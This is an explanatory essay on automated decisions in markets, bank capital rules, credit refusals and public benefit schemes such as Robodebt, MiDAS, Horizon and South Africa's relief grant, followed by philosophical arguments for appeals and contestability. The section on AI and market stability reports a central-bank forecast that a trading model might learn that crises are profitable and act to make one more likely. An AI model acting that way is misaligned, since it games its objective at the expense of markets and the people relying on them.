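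Halts work badly when they cover only part of a market. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in several shares that afternoon, but orders moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers and prices kept falling, according to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange. Firms' own pauses had a similar flaw, because each protected the firm that used it but together they removed the buyers. The SEC therefore approved a common rule in June 2010 that halted a share on every American exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The rule first applied to S&P 500 companies and soon covered more. Berman and others in the industry already wanted to go further with price bands that would block extreme trades while letting ordinary ones continue.

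Exchanges can also cancel trades under rules on "clearly erroneous" prices. On the evening of the flash crash, they agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 pm at a price 60% or more away from the 2:40 price. This cancelled more than 20,000 trades, many of them for ordinary investors, months before the SEC explained the crash. During the Knight episode, the New York exchange announced that it would cancel trades in six stocks at prices at least 30% away from the opening price. *Latest Market Glitch Shows 'Trading Out of Control'* (2012) reports that traders still did not know exactly what had happened. Schapiro credited the new halts and clearer cancellation rules with limiting the damage, in a statement quoted by the law firm CMS (2012).

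Cancelling a trade takes a bargain from one party to undo the other's loss, so the choice of threshold matters. Under the 60% threshold used on 6 May, someone who sold at 59% below the earlier price got no help. Trading firms complained that the exchanges had picked the figure by a process nobody could see, and that not knowing which trades would stand made them less willing to buy in a crisis. The SEC approved more objective standards that September. Knight got little relief from the rules in 2012, because they covered trades in only six of the 154 stocks and most of its bad trades were at believable prices.

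Both remedies depend on recent trades in identical shares, which give everyone a rough idea of what the price should have been. That advantage is unusual, and nobody has a comparable figure for a borrower who is refused a loan. Pausing trading for five seconds or five minutes also does little harm, whereas HMRC caused harm by suspending Child Benefit while it made enquiries.

Central banks worry that AI could make markets harder to steady. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned that firms using similar models might react in the same way under stress and deepen a fall. A trading model might also learn that crises are profitable and act to make one more likely. In lending, the committee warned, a weakness in a widely used model could lead many banks to misjudge the same risks. These are forecasts, though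 the first closely resembles what simpler programs did in 2010. Supervisors may also be slow to notice these risks building up. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across the G20 countries, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI.

### Bank rules with millions of moving parts

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners stand to lose before its creditors do. The international Basel accords set how much capital large banks need. The first accord, in 1988, was 30 pages long, the second, in 2004, was 347, and the third, in 2010, was 616. In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, and Vasileios Madouros, an economist there, argue that this growth has made the rules less effective. The title refers to the way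 a dog catches a frisbee without using physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant.

The simplest measure of a bank's safety is the *leverage ratio*, its capital divided by its total assets. The Basel rules rely mainly on a *risk-weighted ratio*, which counts safe assets for less than risky ones. A bank with £100 billion of assets and £4 billion of capital has a leverage ratio of 4%. If its assets have an average risk weight of 50%, they count as £50 billion and the risk-weighted ratio is 8%. If the bank's model lowers the average weight to 25%, the risk-weighted ratio rises to 16%, although the bank's assets and capital have not changed.

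The 1988 Basel accord had five possible risk weights for a bank's assets, and a supervisor could work out the bank's capital ratio with pen and paper. Later accords let large banks estimate the weights with their own models, which raised the number of calculations from single figures to several million. Haldane and Madouros cite a survey in which more than half of investors did not understand or trust the resulting weights.

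To see whether the added detail helped, Haldane and Madouros examined about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 collapsed or needed government help. The failed banks' risk-weighted ratios had not differed significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios had been lower by a statistically significant 1.2 percentage points on average. Haldane and Madouros attributed this to *overfitting*. A model with many parameters and few years of data fits the chance patterns of those years along with the lasting ones, so it predicts new cases badly.

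The result was the opposite among about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, where the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that risk may be easier to measure at simple banks. They also suggest that an existing leverage limit may have pushed these banks towards riskier assets, whose extra risk the limit did not measure.

That second possibility is also the main argument against relying on a simple rule. If every loan needs the same capital, a bank has a reason to make the riskiest loans, since they pay most. Before 2007, the leverage ratio may have predicted failures well partly because few large banks were trying to satisfy it. Haldane and Madouros acknowledge this danger and would give the two ratios equal standing, so that a bank exploiting one would still be constrained by the other. Kwak (2012) describes the wider dispute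 as one between people who think simple rules are harder to game and people who think a complicated world needs complicated rules.

A later Bank of England paper, *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), supports the more limited claim that simple methods can sometimes do better than complex ones at setting capital requirements, especially where data are scarce or extreme losses are common. It also found that short decision trees could predict bank failure about as well as standard statistical models. All this evidence comes from a single crisis, so the warning about learning too much from a few years also applies to the case for simplicity. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the accords, let banks keep using their own models but required the resulting risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard formulas give.

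### Reasons for refusing a loan

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, have entitled refused applicants in the United States to an *adverse-action notice* stating the lender's specific, principal reasons. These reasons must be factors the lender actually used, even if, like the age of the applicant's car, they have no obvious connection with repaying a loan. The lender cannot say only that she missed the qualifying score, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

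A lender using a traditional points system can easily find its reasons for turning down an applicant. It compares her points on each factor with the average for other applicants and lists the factors on which she fell furthest short. A machine-learning model has no separate points to compare, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Lenders therefore use methods that divide the prediction among the factors. A common one uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to share out the gains from cooperation.

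Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a 10% chance of default and one woman a 24% chance. She has higher card balances and a shorter credit history than the typical applicant. If the typical applicant had her balances, the model would predict 16%, and if the typical applicant had only her short history, it would predict 12%. Adding her balances raises the predicted risk by 6 points if they are added first and 12 if they are added second, so their share is the average, 9 points. Adding her short history raises it by 2 points if it is added first and 8 if it is added second, so its share is 5 points. The two shares add up to the full 14-point difference, and the notice would list card balances first.

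The arithmetic is exact, but the result depends on a comparison group the applicant never sees. Comparing her with people who were narrowly approved, instead of with a typical applicant, could change the order of the reasons. With dozens of related factors, lenders usually estimate each factor's share, and the method may test combinations that no real borrower has. Lenders could instead tell her what change would have got the loan approved, but this may not produce the same list.

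In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, said that lenders may not use a model too complex for them to give accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) added that lenders using after-the-fact explanations must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models. The CFPB withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's entry for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The withdrawal removed a clear official statement that complexity was no excuse, but it did not repeal the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B, so lenders still had to give specific reasons.

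A larger change came in April 2026, when the CFPB published amendments to Regulation B, effective 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB adopted them as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The main amendments remove liability for "disparate impact", meaning practices that look neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. They leave the duty to give reasons unchanged, but removing disparate impact liability could make those reasons less useful. An applicant may learn that a neutral-looking factor led to her rejection but no longer have a claim under the rule based on its unequal effect on people like her. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact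 and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that it is uncertain whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act.

If the reason given is based on a false record, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, she can dispute the record with the credit bureau that supplied it. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything it finds wrong or cannot verify. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study, about a thousand people checked their files, and about one in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute.

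In the United States, a loan applicant can dispute a debt on her credit file without knowing how the scoring model used it, but the dispute covers only the file. If the credit bureau deletes the debt, the loan application is not reopened. She has to ask the lender to reconsider or apply again, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not require the lender to change its answer. In the European Union, by contrast, the score itself can count as an automated decision under the Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling.

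## What went wrong when public bodies automated benefits, debts and accusations?

A person whose benefit office says she owes money can't go to another office, the way a borrower refused by one bank can try another. The state can often take the money from her wages or tax refund while she is still disputing the debt. Since 1999, public bodies in Britain, the Netherlands, Michigan, Australia and Arkansas have used software to demand money or cut support, and have got it wrong for thousands of people. In South Africa, a similar dispute was still before the courts in late November 2026.

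### Robodebt in Australia

Australian working-age benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and recipients report their earnings every fortnight. The tax office's records show what an employer paid someone over a longer period, often a year, but not when in that period the person earned it. In July 2015 the Department of Human Services began comparing the two automatically, in a scheme Australians came to call Robodebt. Its software spread the income in the tax records evenly across the fortnights in each period. If this average was higher than the earnings a person had reported, the software treated that person as overpaid and calculated a debt.

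Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then has no work and draws a benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports no earnings while on the benefit and gets the full payment. The software spreads her yearly income of $26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $100, the software calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights. It bills her for 13 × $450 = $5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging would have been accurate if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, but it fails for people with casual or seasonal work, who are especially likely to need a benefit for part of the year.

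In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The scheme also turned up debts that were probably real. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action had debts that the department had calculated largely from payslips, bank statements and similar records, and Murphy thought their claims were weak.

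The department first wrote to the recipient that the tax office's figures differed from her own and asked her to confirm or update them by a deadline. If she did not reply, or could not produce enough payslips and bank statements, the software used the average. Before 2015, staff had often obtained missing records from employers. Now the recipient had to find them, sometimes for a job she had left years earlier. By late 2016 the department was contacting about 20,000 people a week, up from about 20,000 a year.

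Many of those who appealed won. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, had rejected income averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 cases. Each ruling applied only to the debt under appeal, and the department kept averaging other people's income. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes Royal Commission findings that the department kept its defeats out of the news by accepting them instead of appealing to the tribunal's second tier, where proceedings would have been public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a significant 2017 ruling that such debts were unenforceable.

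The scheme continued until November 2019, although it was already under heavy public criticism at the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. A test case in the Federal Court ended it. The department had claimed about $2,750 from Deanna Amato and taken her tax refund. Once she sued, officials got her actual pay records and reduced the debt to $1.48. The government then agreed to a court declaration that the original debt was invalid. Murphy thought the government could have avoided much of the hardship by either following the tribunal's decisions or challenging them in court.

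In 2021 he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to demand evidence, then published thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had never seen. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that officials would not change how they assessed income. The commission's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the missing legal basis. It also criticises the ombudsman and the tribunal, among others, for failing to hinder the scheme.

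The new documents allowed the class action to add a claim for misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who knowingly or recklessly exceed their powers and cause harm. The government settled for up to $548.5 million, in addition to the refunds and the $112 million it had paid under the 2021 settlement. Beach (2026) approved the deal in June 2026 and wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017. Because the claim never went to trial, the court did not decide whether any individual official was liable.

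Several of the Robodebt Royal Commission's 57 recommendations aim to stop departments ignoring tribunal decisions. In its response, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, Community Legal Centres Australia warned that debt letters still gave little information about how a debt had arisen.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had already tried something similar, and it accused people of fraud as well as claiming money back. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' statements with employers' reports. Employers reported pay by the quarter, and in some cases the software spread that pay evenly over the quarter's weeks, so someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have done both at once.

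When the records disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits, but did not give the facts that had raised the suspicion. She had ten days to reply. If she missed the deadline, or if the software classed her answers as unsatisfactory, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work.

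Fraud carried a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, plus interest. A claimant accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe more than $5,000, and the agency could take it from her wages and tax refunds. She had 30 days to appeal, but that didn't help if she first learned of the accusation when the agency took her tax refund.

A state review examined 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and found no fraud in 93% of them. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece on automated benefit decisions, applies the 93% figure to all the system's flags, but it covers only the findings made without staff. The agency also reviewed about 31,000 findings involving staff, and about 44% of those were wrong. The error rate was lower when staff were involved, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

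In 2015, after claimants sued in federal court, the Michigan agency stopped using the software alone to decide who had committed fraud. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax administration paid parents a childcare allowance, usually in advance, and parents paid the rest of the bill. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her whole share, the administration reclaimed the allowance for the entire year. Suppose a year's care cost €16,000, the allowance covered €15,000, and a mother had receipts for only €500 of her €1,000 share. She would have to repay all €15,000, even though her children had attended and the childminder had received nearly all the money.

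Software played a smaller part in the Dutch scandal than it did in Michigan, although the scandal is often described as the work of an algorithm. From 2013 the administration scored applications for risk using a statistical model that learned from past cases, and staff examined the applications with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model discriminated by using whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as one of its indicators. It fined the administration €2.75 million in 2021, partly for this. Amnesty International reported that the staff received no information about why an application had scored highly.

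Staff also investigated whole groups of parents because they suspected a childminding agency. The national ombudsman reported in 2017 on 232 families whose allowances the administration had stopped in this way. Officials then demanded proof without telling parents which document was missing, and left objections unanswered for long periods. Some parents eventually got their files, but officials had blacked out page after page. If the administration labelled a parent's conduct as intent or gross negligence, she usually could not get an affordable repayment plan, so she could lose her home over a disputed receipt.

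For years, going to court did not help parents, because the highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, agreed that the law required full repayment. In October 2019 it changed its position and held that officials had to consider whether the amount they reclaimed was proportionate. The court later admitted that it had kept to its harsh reading of the law for too long. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, blamed parliament and the judges as well as ministers and officials, and the government resigned the following month. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but the compensation scheme has since recognised many more.

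These parents had a formal right to object and a right to go to court, and the rule was fairly easy to understand by Dutch standards. Explaining the risk model to them would not have changed what they had to repay, but a court willing to question the rule would have.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled and older people wash, eat and get out of bed at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgement to recommend their weekly hours of care. The state's Department of Human Services then began using an algorithm to set the hours. The nurse still asked more than 200 questions, but the software used about 60 of the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, and the group largely determined the hours.

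The programme served roughly 8,000 people. Some gained hours and many lost them, including people whose condition had not improved. The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse could not tell her why and had no power to restore the hours.

Some of the cuts resulted from how the categories worked. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer who represented people in the programme, described an assessor recording that a man with an amputated foot had no foot problems, because the foot was missing. Other cuts came from mistakes in the code. Lawyers discovered during the litigation that the software did not handle cerebral palsy correctly, and that the vendor had used a version that left out diabetes. Neither mistake was visible in the department's letters, and in 2016 a federal judge found that the letters did not explain the cuts well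 enough to satisfy constitutional due process.

The courts stopped the algorithm because of how the department had adopted it. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and let people comment before it takes effect. The department had announced changes to the programme without making clear that an algorithm would set the hours. Arkansas's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the department in 2017, and a trial judge made the ban permanent in 2018. The department replaced the method the following year. The algorithm's critics therefore won by showing that the public had not had a proper chance to comment, which was much easier than proving how many hours anyone should have received.

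### The Post Office's Horizon accounts

Self-employed people called subpostmasters run most branches of Britain's state-owned Post Office. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that recorded each sale and calculated how much cash a branch should hold. If the till held less, Horizon showed a shortfall. The Post Office insisted that subpostmasters repay shortfalls from their own money, and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

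Software faults caused some of those shortfalls. In 2015, for example, a subpostmistress in Scotland transferred £8,000 to a second counter she ran. A fault left the confirmation screen open, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

A subpostmaster who thought a figure was wrong could not mark it as disputed in Horizon. To keep trading, she had to pay the shortfall or accept it as a debt, and then phone a helpline. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having such problems. If the Post Office sued her for the money, it relied on a reading of her contract that the High Court rejected in March 2019. The court held that the contract made subpostmasters liable only for losses they had caused through negligence, carelessness or error.

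The rules of evidence in criminal courts also made Horizon records hard to challenge. A 1984 law had required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, thought this impractical, and Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working correctly unless there was evidence that it was not. Without a rule like this, prosecutors might need a technical witness to prove every telephone bill or breath test. But in Horizon cases, Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records containing evidence of faults, so defendants had to persuade their accuser to hand them over.

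Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,600. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for records that might reveal a fault but did not get what they needed. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and those of 38 others, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon.

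British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office itself brought most of these prosecutions. Many others lost savings or businesses without being charged. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, put the number of people eligible for compensation at about 10,000.

The breakthrough came when 555 claimants sued together and obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon had repeatedly caused false shortfalls. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the cost of the litigation. A television drama in January 2024 made the remaining convictions a national political issue, and Parliament overturned most of them by statute that May. In 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption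 about computer evidence.

### South Africa's relief grant

The South African case involves many more people. In May 2020, during the pandemic, the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for working-age adults with little or no income. It now pays R370 a month to about 8 million people. People have to apply online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks applicants' names against government databases, including those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance, and checks their bank accounts for deposits. Deposits of more than R624 in a month disqualify them.

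The databases are often out of date, so someone who lost a job months ago can still appear to have one. allAfrica's *South Africa*, a history of the grant by the news service GroundUp, reports that SASSA rejected 2.1 million applicants in the grant's first weeks because they were on the unemployment insurance database, and later said that up to 85% of those rejections may have been wrong. The bank check is also flawed because it counts deposits regardless of their purpose. Daily Maverick gives the example of someone who loses the grant because money collected from relatives for an aunt's funeral looks like income. Two staff members of the Centre for Applied Legal Studies, which represented an outside organisation in the case, wrote the article, but the government does not deny that the check works this way.

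An applicant could appeal to a tribunal within 90 days, but the regulations barred her from submitting anything she had not provided in her application. The application form had nowhere to upload a funeral notice or a letter from a former employer, so the tribunal saw the same incomplete record that had led to the rejection.

Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the regulations and won in the High Court in Pretoria in January 2025. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the judge, Twala (2025), accepted that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud, but held that both checks were unconstitutional as the regulations used them. He also held that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments. The government had argued that applicants should keep their entries in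 its databases up to date, which Twala called absurd because the databases belong to the government. He ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices as well as online, and deleted the word "not" from the regulation so that appeals could include new evidence. The government's lawyers had conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

Twala also found that the government was using these barriers to save money. When it tightened the rules in April 2022, applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The government estimated that about 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify but budgeted for 10.5 million. The National Treasury denied any improper purpose. It called the bank check the most reliable evidence of income available and argued that ignoring gifts and loans could add up to R60 billion a year to the cost.

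The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury now warned that complying with the whole judgment, which also requires a plan to raise the grant, could cost up to R139 billion a year. *South Africa* (Damons, 2026) reports that the judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the two organisations told the court that a third of the database checks were wrong and that the tribunal rejected 99% of appeals. Both figures come from one side of the case. The 99% figure is also weak evidence of how many rejections were correct, because a tribunal that sees only the original data will usually repeat the original mistake.

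The court had not given judgment by 26 November 2026, when allAfrica reported that the wait was also delaying a permanent income support policy. The R624 limit on income and deposits still applied, according to Briefly News' *SASSA Explains How R370 Grant Beneficiaries Can Update Their Banking Details*.

### How much of the harm came from opacity

The Contrarian blames bad automated decisions partly on scores that no one can fully explain and logic that vendors keep secret. That describes Arkansas fairly well, but an accountant could have explained Robodebt's error in a few minutes with two payslips, and the South African bank check can be described in one sentence. Australian tribunal members understood Robodebt's error well enough to rule against the department about 29 times, but they had no power to make it stop averaging income in cases they had not heard.

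The people who received the demands were in a worse position than the tribunal. Most of them never learned that the demands relied on an average, so they could not object to it, and a claimant in Michigan could hardly rebut a suspicion that the agency had not described. The agencies could easily have prevented this by including the missing facts in their letters. A woman who saw "$1,000 a fortnight" next to the months when she had no job would have recognised the mistake without knowing anything about software.

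Horizon was much harder to understand. No subpostmaster could have found a fault in it by studying her receipts, and even the High Court needed expert witnesses and Fujitsu's internal records. The Arkansas coding errors were also found only because lawyers could question people who knew the software. In both cases the harm lasted longer because the software was hard to understand, and the public body made it worse by trusting the output and leaving the people affected to disprove it.

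Software made all these mistakes easier to repeat. Australian officials had used averaging before 2015, but checking each case took staff time, which limited how many people they could pursue. Automation removed that limit, but answering a demand took the recipient as much work as before. The Australian government explicitly aimed to save money, and expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. Such an aim gives officials a reason not to look hard for errors in the government's favour.

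These cases are a poor sample for judging how dangerous complicated systems are. They became famous because somebody eventually proved the decisions wrong, which is easiest when the error is simple. A statistical model that wrongly refused one applicant in fifty, for reasons spread across hundreds of factors, might never lead to a test case like Deanna Amato's.

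## Why should automated decisions stay open to challenge?

Writers on law and philosophy have given four main reasons for keeping automated decisions open to challenge, even when a model makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced. First, such a model may still wrongly refuse one applicant in fifty, and appeals can correct mistakes, although the deciding body could argue that money spent on appeals would be better spent on improving the model. Second, a hearing shows respect for the person. Third, the ability to object protects people from unchecked power. Fourth, power may be legitimate only if people can assess the reasons behind its use. Only some of these arguments require the affected person to understand the decision.

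### Appeals as a way of finding mistakes

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains why a state might fund appeals instead of spending the same money on making first decisions more accurate. He argues that losing parties often know something about whether the decision was a mistake, and because appealing takes effort, those with a good case are more likely to appeal. Appeal tribunals therefore see a small group of cases in which mistakes are unusually common.

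In a later article, *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), Shavell adds that the threat of an appeal improves first decisions, at no cost when nobody needs to appeal. A program has no reputation to protect, so the threat has to influence the people who design and run the system, which it failed to do in the department behind Robodebt.

This argument holds even if the affected person understands neither the software nor the decision. As in the Child Benefit cases, a fact about her own life can be enough to show a mistake, if the reviewer can recognise the mistake when she points it out.

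### Why reviewing everything can make matters worse

Suppose a benefit agency's software refuses 10,000 applications, 500 of them wrongly. The agency's reviewers reach the right answer 90% of the time. If they review every refusal, they correct 450 of the mistakes and miss 50, but also overturn 950 of the 9,500 correct refusals. The agency ends up with 1,000 errors, twice as many as before.

Now suppose the agency reviews only the cases of people who appeal, and that 60% of the wrongly refused (300 people) and 5% of the rightly refused (475) do so. The reviewers correct 270 of the 300 mistakes and wrongly overturn about 48 of the 475 correct refusals. That leaves about 278 errors: 200 wrongly refused people who never appealed, 30 whose appeals failed and the 48 new mistakes.

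The reviewers overturn about 318 of the 775 decisions they see, an overturn rate of 41%, although only 5% of the refusals were wrong. A reader who mistook the overturn rate for the error rate would think the software was wrong about eight times as often as it is.

| Who gets a review | Reviews | Errors afterwards | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 500 | – |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,000 | 14% |
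| 60% of the wrongly refused and 5% of the rightly refused | 775 | 278 | 41% |
| The same number of people, chosen at random | 775 | 539 | 14% |
| 60% of the wrongly refused and 50% of the rightly refused | 5,050 | 705 | 15% |

The result depends above all on people knowing something about their own cases. If they know nothing and appeal at random, errors rise to 539. With these reviewers, appeals reduce errors only if people wrongly refused are more than about 2.1 times as likely to appeal as those rightly refused. In the main example they are 12 times as likely. A parent wrongly recorded as an emigrant knows the record is wrong, but a borrower may not know whether her credit score is too low, in which case the reviewer learns very little from her decision to appeal.

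The example also assumes that reviewers can see information the software lacked. Suppose they have only the same misleading database, as the South African grant tribunal did, and so catch just 10% of the mistakes people bring to them. If they still overturn 10% of the correct refusals, errors rise to about 518.

The example also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. The 950 new errors in the second row are payments to people who did not qualify, and the 450 corrected errors are refusals of people who did. If a wrongful refusal does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a wrongful payment, reviewing every case reduces total harm even though it doubles the number of errors. The example leaves out applications the software wrongly approved, since the people who gain from those mistakes have no reason to appeal.

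Reviewers in the example judge each file without treating the appeal itself as evidence. The economist Edward Schwartz criticised Shavell for a similar assumption, which Shavell (1996) defended in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*. Schwartz had a point, because 39% of the people who appeal in the main example have been wrongly refused, and a reviewer who knew this could reasonably give them more benefit of the doubt. But once people learned that appealing in itself improved their odds, more people with weak cases would appeal, and an appeal would become weaker evidence of a mistake.

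### A hearing as a form of respect

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks people are owed a hearing even if it does not change the result. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, Waldron (2011) observes that people who demand the rule of law, such as the lawyers for detainees at Guantanamo Bay, usually want those affected to have a chance to answer the case against them. Lon Fuller's eight requirements for the rule of law concern the form of rules and do not include this chance, so Waldron adds ten procedural requirements. These include an impartial tribunal, a lawyer, the right to present evidence and argue about what the law means, reasons that respond to those arguments, and some right of appeal.

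Waldron starts from the idea that a person has her own view of what she did and how the rule applies to it. Officials can decide what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house without asking for its view. If they treat a person the same way, they ignore that people are "beings capable of explaining themselves". Waldron concludes that government should not impose a penalty, a stigma or a serious loss on anyone without a hearing. His earlier lecture series, *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2009), describes dignity as a high rank that societies once reserved for nobles and now owe to everyone.

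Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, made a similar argument about welfare. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court ruled against a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without first giving him a hearing. The Court weighed his interest, the risk of error and the cost to the government. Mashaw objected that the Court treated accuracy as the only purpose of a hearing. In a 1981 article he wrote that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that losing the chance to do so "denies our self-worth".

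On this view, the affected person or her representative has to understand the case against her and the tribunal's answer to her arguments. She doesn't need to know how the software produced its result, because a justification gives her something to argue with. Michigan's fraud questionnaire failed this test because it left out the grounds for suspicion.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. He points out that an overworked official may dislike a claimant, or may air her failings and then decide her case in minutes. Some people find an online therapy program easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. The wish for a human listener might also fade as people get used to machines. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* goes further and suggests that the public may one day demand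 decisions by AI.

But a rushed and contemptuous hearing would fail Waldron's test too, since he asks for a tribunal that listens and responds. It is less clear whether software could do this. A language model can take in a claimant's argument and write a relevant answer, but people who value a hearing as recognition by another person may not think that is enough.

Waldron admits that letting people argue at hearings about what the law means makes it less predictable, and so makes it harder to plan a life or a business. He thinks the rule of law requires both argument and predictability, and that the tension between them is largely unavoidable. His list also applies only to losses that government imposes, so it does not directly cover someone whose bank refuses her a loan.

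### Freedom from unchecked power

The political philosopher Philip Pettit bases his argument on the idea that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. Many people think it is enough that nobody actually interferes. Pettit often uses the example of a slave with a kind master. The slave may never be beaten but is still unfree, because the master could order a beating at any time. In *Three Mistakes about Democracy* (2015), Pettit calls this idea of freedom "freedom as non-domination" and traces it to the tradition that inspired the American and French revolutions.

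Governments have to interfere in people's lives, for example by taxing them and deciding who gets benefits. In *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), Pettit argues that people can remain free under such interference only if they share control over how the government does it. Elections give them some control, but a majority can neglect a minority, and officials make millions of decisions that voters never review. People therefore also need to be able to contest particular decisions. Pettit compares voters to a law's authors and people who contest decisions to its editors.

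In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit sets three conditions for contesting decisions: officials must decide on grounds that others can dispute, people need a channel for their objections, and a suitable forum must hear them. In a handout for a 2024 lecture, he says that contestation requires freedom of information, expression and association, and that it includes protest in the media, the courts and the streets. He also counts citizens' mere readiness to protest, because officials who expect resistance have a reason to behave well.

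A claimant can benefit from this control without understanding the decision in her case, as long as someone else can find out what the deciding body is doing and force it to change. For example, two campaigning organisations brought the challenge to the relief grant rules, though millions of South Africans had an interest in it. Pettit's argument also gives one reason to worry about the forecast that people will lose their influence over law, because a well-meaning system that nobody could overrule would be like the kind master.

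Pettit's argument will not persuade people who care only about results. A parent whose Child Benefit arrives every month does not lose money just because HMRC could stop it by mistake. Pettit would say that she is still at HMRC's mercy unless she can make it consider her objections, and the main disagreement is over whether being at its mercy is bad in itself. His argument also sets a demanding standard for appeals, which the Australian tribunal's rulings on one debt at a time did not meet.

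### Reasons that people can assess

In *The Right to Explanation* (2021), Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that the affected person's own understanding matters most. She starts with what makes something a right. It must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, no other measure can protect that interest equally well, and the burden it imposes must be tolerable.

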